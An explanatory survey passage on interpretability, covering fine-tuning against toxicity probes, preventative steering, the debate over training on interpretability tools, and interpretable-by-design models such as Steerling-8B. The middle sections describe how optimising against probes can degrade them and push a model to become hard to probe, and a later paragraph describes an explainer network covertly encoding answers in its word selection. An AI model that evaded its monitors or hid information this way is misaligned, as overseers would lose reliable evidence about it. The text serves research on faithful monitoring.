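After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The probes chose successful corrections about as well as they had on the original model's activations, which is encouraging evidence that the training had not destroyed the signal. They caution that further optimisation might change this.

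### Two ways to train on a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (October 2025), Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of using a probe when training Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Their linear probes predicted whether the model's replies to hostile online comments were toxic.

Their first method, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of replies. The original model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe picked the least toxic, $y^+$, and the most toxic, $y^-$. The loss is

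$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original give to a reply, $\sigma$ turns a number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Lowering this loss makes the preferred reply relatively more likely. For comparison, they also chose pairs with an ordinary classifier that read only the text.

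The second method trained the model to predict toxic comments and penalised it when the probe detected toxicity in its activations:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) + \lambda\,p(h_\theta).$$

This could help a model learn from unfiltered text without picking up the text's tone. Here the gradient passes through the probe into the model's activations, whereas the preference method uses the probe only before training and leaves it out of the loss.

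The table shows how often the models gave toxic replies after fine-tuning, and how well probes could still detect toxicity. The researchers trained the held-out probes before fine-tuning but didn't use them in it. They fit the retrained probes to the fine-tuned model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies (%) | Held-out probes (AUROC) | Retrained probes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
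| Preferences from one probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22 to 23 per cent of the time. Choosing preferences with probes reduced this rate and kept toxicity easy to detect. Training on toxic comments increased the rate, and the penalty did little to limit the increase. The penalty also lowered the AUROC of the single probe used in training to 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so the information was still in the activations, in a slightly different form.

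Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training keeps toxicity detectable because the model has to distinguish the two replies that the probe separated. This is speculative, since the text classifier also separated pairs of replies, yet detection got worse after training on its choices. They ran each experiment only once and tested 100 replies per model, so a 3-percentage-point difference in toxicity is three replies. They also can't tell whether training removed the underlying tendency or only changed what the model wrote.

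The result does fit the Goodfire study in one respect, since probes in both remained useful when researchers used them to judge text instead of passing gradients through them. Two studies of different behaviours don't establish a rule, especially since the toxicity penalty also did only slight damage.

### Steering or ablating during fine-tuning

Engineers can also use a direction in the activations to influence what a model learns, without turning that direction into a score. Persona vectors are directions for traits such as flattery or malice. To find one, researchers typically collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. For each trait, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combined 20 prompts with five phrasings of an instruction to show the trait.

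Adding such a vector during fine-tuning can, perhaps surprisingly, stop the model from acquiring the trait. Suppose the training texts flatter the reader, and matching their tone requires a strength of 1 along the flattery direction. If the weights supply a strength $a$ and the engineers add $c$, the loss might be

$$(a + c - 1)^2.$$

With $c = 0$, training raises $a$ to 1, and the model learns to flatter. With $c = 1$, the loss is already 0 at $a = 0$, so training does not change the weights. The engineers remove the added vector after training, which also removes the flattery. This method is called preventative steering.

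Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the component along the direction during training. In the example, the strength is 0 whatever $a$ is, so gradient descent does not raise $a$. But the loss stays at 1, and training can still lower it through another direction, as in the pirate example. Ablation is therefore better suited to data that the model can fit without the unwanted concept. Goodfire cites both methods as inspirations for its work on guiding training.

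Neel Nanda, who worked on concept ablation, says that it seems to work to some extent. He thinks this is because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. The intervention has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do well, but if the data also allow an acceptable solution, it only has to make the unwanted one harder to reach.

Both methods assume that a direction keeps its meaning while the weights change. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does not establish whether its map of persona vectors still holds after fine-tuning. It found that a vector from one fine-tuned model could work in a related model where the usual extraction procedure had failed, so at least some directions carry over between models.

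### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Simple selection shows part of the reason. Suppose a probe's score for an answer is $m = b + e$, where $b$ is the answer's real quality and $e$ is the probe's error, both measured from their averages. If $b$ and $e$ are independent and follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of an answer with score $m$ is

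$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,m.$$

If the variances are equal, only half of a high score reflects quality. Choosing the highest-scoring answer still improves quality, but by less than the gain in score.

Training on a probe's score can make the probe less accurate, because it changes the model the probe was fitted to. The probe learns a relation between activations and behaviour from examples, and the objective does not require that relation to hold as the weights change. A better score after training could therefore reflect better behaviour, a less accurate probe, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence that was not used in training.

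### Should explanations be kept for testing?

This concern became a public dispute in 2026, after Goodfire described its plans to use interpretability tools in training. Critics want to reserve such tools for checking finished models. If developers train only on a model's outputs, they can look at its activations for evidence that the outputs don't provide. If they also train on the activations and then find nothing wrong, the model may be better, or the test may have become less informative. Some critics call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". They also worry that Goodfire will sell such methods to the companies building the most capable models.

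Nanda defends the research but does not claim that developers should already apply it to their most capable models. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what people want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify through activations, such as getting a model to behave well for reasons other than being tested. Interpretability also covers many techniques, so training that spoils one linear probe may not affect other kinds of probe or tools that describe activations in words.

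Nanda also doubts that there is much of an independent test to protect yet, because no current lie detector seems trustworthy enough and developers are still experimenting with interpretability in safety assessments. Nanda thinks training against a fixed probe may leave researchers able to train a new one afterwards, but worries more about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, because this pushes the model to become hard to probe at all.

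The critics reply that they expect companies to adopt any technique that seems useful unless someone has already shown that it does harm, and they think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda considered early adoption unlikely because adding probes would complicate expensive training systems. Others in the discussion thought the changes would take an engineer only a few days.

Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and for testing before release. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, whereas tools for a test before release can be slower and more thorough. Goodfire accepts that the separation would be imperfect, since many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent information, and a change that defeats one tool might weaken others.

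The critics are right that a probe used in training can no longer provide independent evidence about the trained model. The two probe studies don't show whether using a probe this way also makes other tools less reliable, because they tested only probes for the same behaviour. A more demanding experiment would plant several known faults in a model, train against a probe for one of them, and then test whether investigators using other tools could still find the rest.

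## Training a model so that its explanations hold

Penalties and rewards can improve an explanation more than they improve the model's behaviour. Another approach is to decide first what an explanation should predict, then design the model and its training so that those predictions hold. Training on inputs with missing words makes it valid to remove a word. Making the model predict from named variables ensures that it uses the variables in the explanation. If the output is a sum of contributions, removing one is guaranteed to change the output by the amount given in the explanation.

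### Making a missing word familiar

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) changed the training of a language model, RoBERTa, so that inputs with hidden words are no longer unlike its training data. RoBERTa learns by predicting words that have been replaced with a mask token. Such models usually train with only 12 to 15 per cent of the words masked, and fine-tuning them for a particular task can make them lose the ability to handle mask tokens.

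Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch of training texts unchanged. In each text in the other half, it masks a randomly chosen share of the words, from 0 to 100 per cent. The model learns to predict the right label for both the unchanged and the masked texts.

An explanation may still pick out words in a pattern that random masking rarely produces. The researchers therefore recorded the model's activations on randomly masked texts and tested whether texts masked according to an explanation produced similar activations. This test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar.

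The faithfulness test masks the highest-scoring words (10 per cent of the text, for example), recomputes the scores, masks the next 10 per cent and so on. As in ROAR, removing the words that a faithful explanation ranks highest should reduce performance more than removing random words, but this test uses the same network that the explanation describes. Scores computed by masking words were generally more faithful than gradient scores, and the results were very consistent across 16 datasets. The test favours masking-based scores because it also masks words, but training has at least prepared the model for masked text.

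Masked training can also change which features a model uses. In the earlier income example, the model used an applicant's annual income and ignored the matching monthly figure. If the lender had masked fields at random during training, the lowest-loss model would have used the monthly figure whenever the annual one was missing. Masking either field alone would then leave the output at 1, and masking both would lower it to 0. Scores of 0.5 for each field, which were misleading for the original model, would be accurate for this one because it can use either field when the other is missing.

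### Sending the prediction through named variables

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. As Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe it, the model first estimates a set of concepts $c$ that people have chosen, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; c \;\rightarrow\; y.$$

For example, an X-ray network might estimate whether a joint shows bone spurs and narrowing, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and compute an arthritis score of

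$$s = 2\,c_{\text{spurs}} + 3\,c_{\text{narrowing}}.$$

Training needs labels for both the concepts and the diagnosis, with a loss for each. A radiologist who sees that the network has wrongly reported spurs can change $c_{\text{spurs}}$ from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by exactly 2. The score can depend only on these two concepts.

The drawback is that the model has no proper way to use a sign of arthritis that nobody labelled when it computes the score. Some researchers have therefore added a side channel, called a residual, that carries other information around the concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) note that this improves performance but also lets unintended information reach the prediction. A general language model almost certainly needs such a channel, because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word.

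### An exact sum with a residual

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion weights, has both named concepts and a residual. In an ordinary language model, the last activation $h$ goes to an output layer, which multiplies it by a vector $W_y$ to get the logit for each possible word $y$. Steerling first splits the activation into

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

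Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is its direction. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for concepts that the model learns without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. Because the output layer is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

Suppose the model is writing a match report and has to choose between "goal" and "target". The contributions might be:

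| | "goal" | "target" |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Journalistic tone | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Business | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| All unnamed concepts | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 5.0 | 4.0 |

If these are the only two options, "goal" has a probability of 73 per cent. Removing "sports" and leaving everything else fixed must change the logits to 2.0 and 3.5, which lowers its probability to 18 per cent. Anyone can predict this from the table without rerunning the model.

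Now suppose that "goal" still has a logit of 5.0, but "sports" contributes 0.3, the other concepts 0.2 and the residual 4.5. Removing "sports" will lower the logit by exactly 0.3, so the explanation still satisfies agreement. But it leaves 90 per cent of the logit unexplained, and the residual may contain more information about sport. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs therefore also require the concepts to account for a stated minimum share of the prediction and to be accurately named.

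The sum is exact by construction, because Steerling computes the residual by subtracting the concepts from $h$ and then adds them back. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the subtraction and addition as consecutive steps in its diagram of the model. The last activation of any finished network could be split the same way, using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for the concepts and its reconstruction error as the residual. Steerling's design matters because training pushes the residual to be small and the concepts to match their names. For example, training randomly drops parts of the residual so that the output layer learns to rely on it less.

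### Building Steerling-8B

Guide Labs sells this approach, and its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, promotes it as a new paradigm in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). Adebayo also led the work that tested saliency maps by scrambling model weights. Most of the evidence about Steerling comes from Guide Labs.

To get its concepts, the company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag them. It then grouped and merged the roughly 500 million tags into a library of over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tones of voice. A second model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

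In a small study, people saw the words most characteristic of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72. These ratings support the library's names, but they don't show what information the matching variables in Steerling contain.

Steerling trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), then on 150 billion more with extra mathematics and code. Over a trillion of the first 1.2 trillion tokens came from web pages and from questions and answers generated from those pages. The model learns by filling in masked tokens.

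The concept labels apply to whole passages and don't say which words express a concept. If $k_t$ is a concept's strength at token $t$, training treats

$$1 - \prod_t (1-k_t)$$

as the probability that the concept appears somewhere among the masked tokens of the passage. Two tokens with strengths of 0.5 give 0.75, for example. Other terms in the loss train the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss, and discourage overlap between the two.

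### What the design costs

The concept module contains about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters. In a model with 10 million parameters, it would contain about 89 per cent. The share falls as the model grows because, for a fixed library, the module grows in proportion to the length of the activations, while the rest of the network grows with the number of layers times the square of that length.

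Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module, across three orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted the best loss at each amount of compute $C$ to a curve proportional to $C^{\alpha}$. Adding the module changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for models that predict the next word, and from −0.053 to −0.072 for models like Steerling. Taken literally, these exponents mean that models with the module improve faster as compute increases, but the researchers think the difference is mostly because the module takes up so much of the smallest models. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases.

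One of their fits predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, close to the actual 2.72. This shows that the loss was fairly predictable, but not how much lower it would have been without the concept module. Comparisons with other companies' models can't show that difference either, because those models also differ in their data and training. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

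| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company says the base model is within about 10 per cent of its peers on average, although those peers used 2 to 16 times more compute. The table supports this, with Steerling 11 per cent below the peers' average. But the instruction-trained version, which is closer to what people would use, is 26 per cent below. Most of the peers also date from 2023 or 2024.

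Concepts account for 88 per cent of the base model's output, measured by the size of their contributions. That figure includes roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output comes from concepts a person can identify by name. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the company kept the residual because a model trained without one did worse in a smaller trial.

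### Changing what the model writes

The formula predicts how removing a concept just before the output layer will change the logits. To control what Steerling writes, Guide Labs usually adds a concept's direction to the activations at many earlier layers. The addition passes through the rest of the network, so the formula can't predict the result.

This kind of steering worked poorly at first. About a third of the concepts tested, mainly less common ones, never became active, however strongly the company steered toward them. The researchers attributed this to a lack of validity, because training had never included such additions. After they added short training phases that did, the model's steering score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Before those phases, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

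Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) claims that users can fix a harmful output by finding the concepts behind it and suppressing them. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested a similar idea on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). They used 132 cases written by a doctor, each with a hazard that needed attention. Steerling initially recognised the hazard in 47 cases and missed it in 85. For each case, the researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with recognising that type of hazard.

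| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Changing Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. For comparison, the researchers computed a steering direction for an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5, after its training. Steering along this direction at high strength corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. The two models differ in many ways, but Steerling's design gave it no visible advantage in this test.

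Some of the changes in Steerling's answers may be noise, because the baseline answers were generated with random sampling and the test used a keyword search to judge whether each answer recognised the hazard. The test measured whole answers, whereas the guarantee covers only the immediate change in the logits, so the results don't contradict the formula. They do cast doubt on the claim that people can correct the model's mistakes by editing its concepts.

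Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered ordinary language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each steered the model towards their own task when applied alone, but towards an unrelated task when applied together. These problems can't occur in Steerling's last step, which is linear by design, but they could occur in the layers below.

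Another outside study, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), used Steerling's contributions without testing them. It gave the model 45 medical prompts and examined which concepts changed when examples in the prompt made the model more overconfident. The largest changes were in general concepts about procedures and reasoning, not in medical ones.

### What a concept's name can leave out

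Concept leakage occurs when a variable carries information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries gender. Suppose two match reports are equally about sport, but the variable has a strength of 0.8 for the men's match and 0.6 for the women's. If $K_{\text{sports}}\cdot W_{\text{goal}}$ is 3.75, the variable contributes 3.0 to "goal" in the first report and 2.25 in the second. Removing the variable has exactly the predicted effect in both, so the calculated contributions are correct, but someone reading its name would not learn that gender affected the output.

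Leakage occurs because the loss for predicting words rewards any useful information in the concept strengths. To address this, Koh and colleagues trained the part that estimates concepts separately and gave the later part the correct labels during training. Guide Labs did the same at first, but gradually replaced the labels with the model's own estimates because no labels are available when people use the model. By the end of the second stage, training used only the estimates, so the loss again rewarded extra information in them.

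*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures of leakage. One measures the extra information that concepts carry about the answer, and the other measures the information they carry about one another. Both strongly predict how models behave when someone changes a concept.

According to Papernotes' *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a summary of a position paper, when the concept labels are incomplete, a model needs some leakage to be accurate and respond properly to changes. Accepting leakage is reasonable if the aim is good predictions, but it is a problem for a refused applicant who has to trust the concept's name.

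Even when the concept names are accurate, the explanation covers only the last step. It shows that "sports" made "goal" more likely, but not why "sports" was active. That depends on the layers below, which contain most of the parameters and are as opaque as in any other network. Guide Labs says its guarantee is not "a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

The model's other explanations are weaker. Steerling scores input words using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The method follows a path from the mask to the word, and every point between them is a blend of the two that never occurs in training. The company defines this kind of explanation as the effect of masking one word, but the scores need not match that effect. To link an output to training data, Steerling retrieves similar passages, but the company doesn't claim that those passages caused the output.

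### Building sparse features into every layer

Restricting a network's internal layers is another way to make explanations refer to what the network uses. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ParityTransformer, a language model with a built-in step that does what a sparse autoencoder does after training. Before each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, this step rewrites the activation using a few entries from a large dictionary. The MLP receives only those entries, so it can't use anything that the dictionary leaves out.

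A simple formula computes the directions in the dictionary, so the model doesn't have to learn or store them. In the larger model, any two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.045. The network can learn to use these directions because they are in place from the start of training, unlike the frozen random dictionaries in the earlier tests of sparse autoencoders.

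The ParityTransformer did at least as well as an ordinary network with a sparse autoencoder when researchers probed for concepts. It did better on steering and detailed causal interventions, which are more relevant to faithfulness. But its features aren't labeled in advance, so someone still has to work out what each one means. The evidence comes only from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

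The larger model needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute for similar ability. In 2025, Gao and colleagues put the figure at 100 to 1,000 times for models in which most weights are zero, a design that makes it easier to trace how one part of the model affects another.

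### The dispute over designed models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. If only a model designed for explanation can be explained faithfully, a bank that chooses a black box takes a risk that no later explanation can remove. According to Madsen and colleagues' position paper on the two paradigms, supporters of this view accept that companies currently prefer general-purpose models but expect legal duties and costly mistakes to make that choice less attractive. Most researchers also try only to improve predictions, so models designed for explanation are always behind, and the current gap may exaggerate how much performance they have to give up.

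The position paper objects that most insurers and lenders lack the expertise to build their own interpretable networks, so they have to choose between ready-made black boxes and simple models such as decision trees, which it describes as uncompetitive. This objection is stronger for text and images than for loan applications, since Rudin's examples suggest that simple models often do about as well as black boxes on structured data.

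Another objection is that designers usually make only part of a network interpretable. Neural module networks, for example, answer a question by writing a short program, such as one that finds the numbers in a text, filters them and picks the largest. The program is readable, but each step is a black-box network that may not perform the operation it is named for.

Some claims that a model's explanations are faithful by design have also turned out to be wrong. In one design, an explainer network selects a few words and a second network predicts the answer from those words alone, so the explanation seems faithful by construction. But if researchers train the two networks together, the explainer can learn to encode the answer in its selection. It might select "the" from every positive film review and "a" from every negative one. The second network would then use the selected words, but those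 words would not show how the explainer had recognised a positive review.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that companies deserve praise for choosing interpretable models, as long as they also measure the faithfulness of the explanations. If a loan model is a weighted sum of recorded fields, measuring faithfulness takes little more than checking the arithmetic. A bank that used a concept bottleneck would also have to test whether a variable named "financial stability" carried information about gender or postcode.
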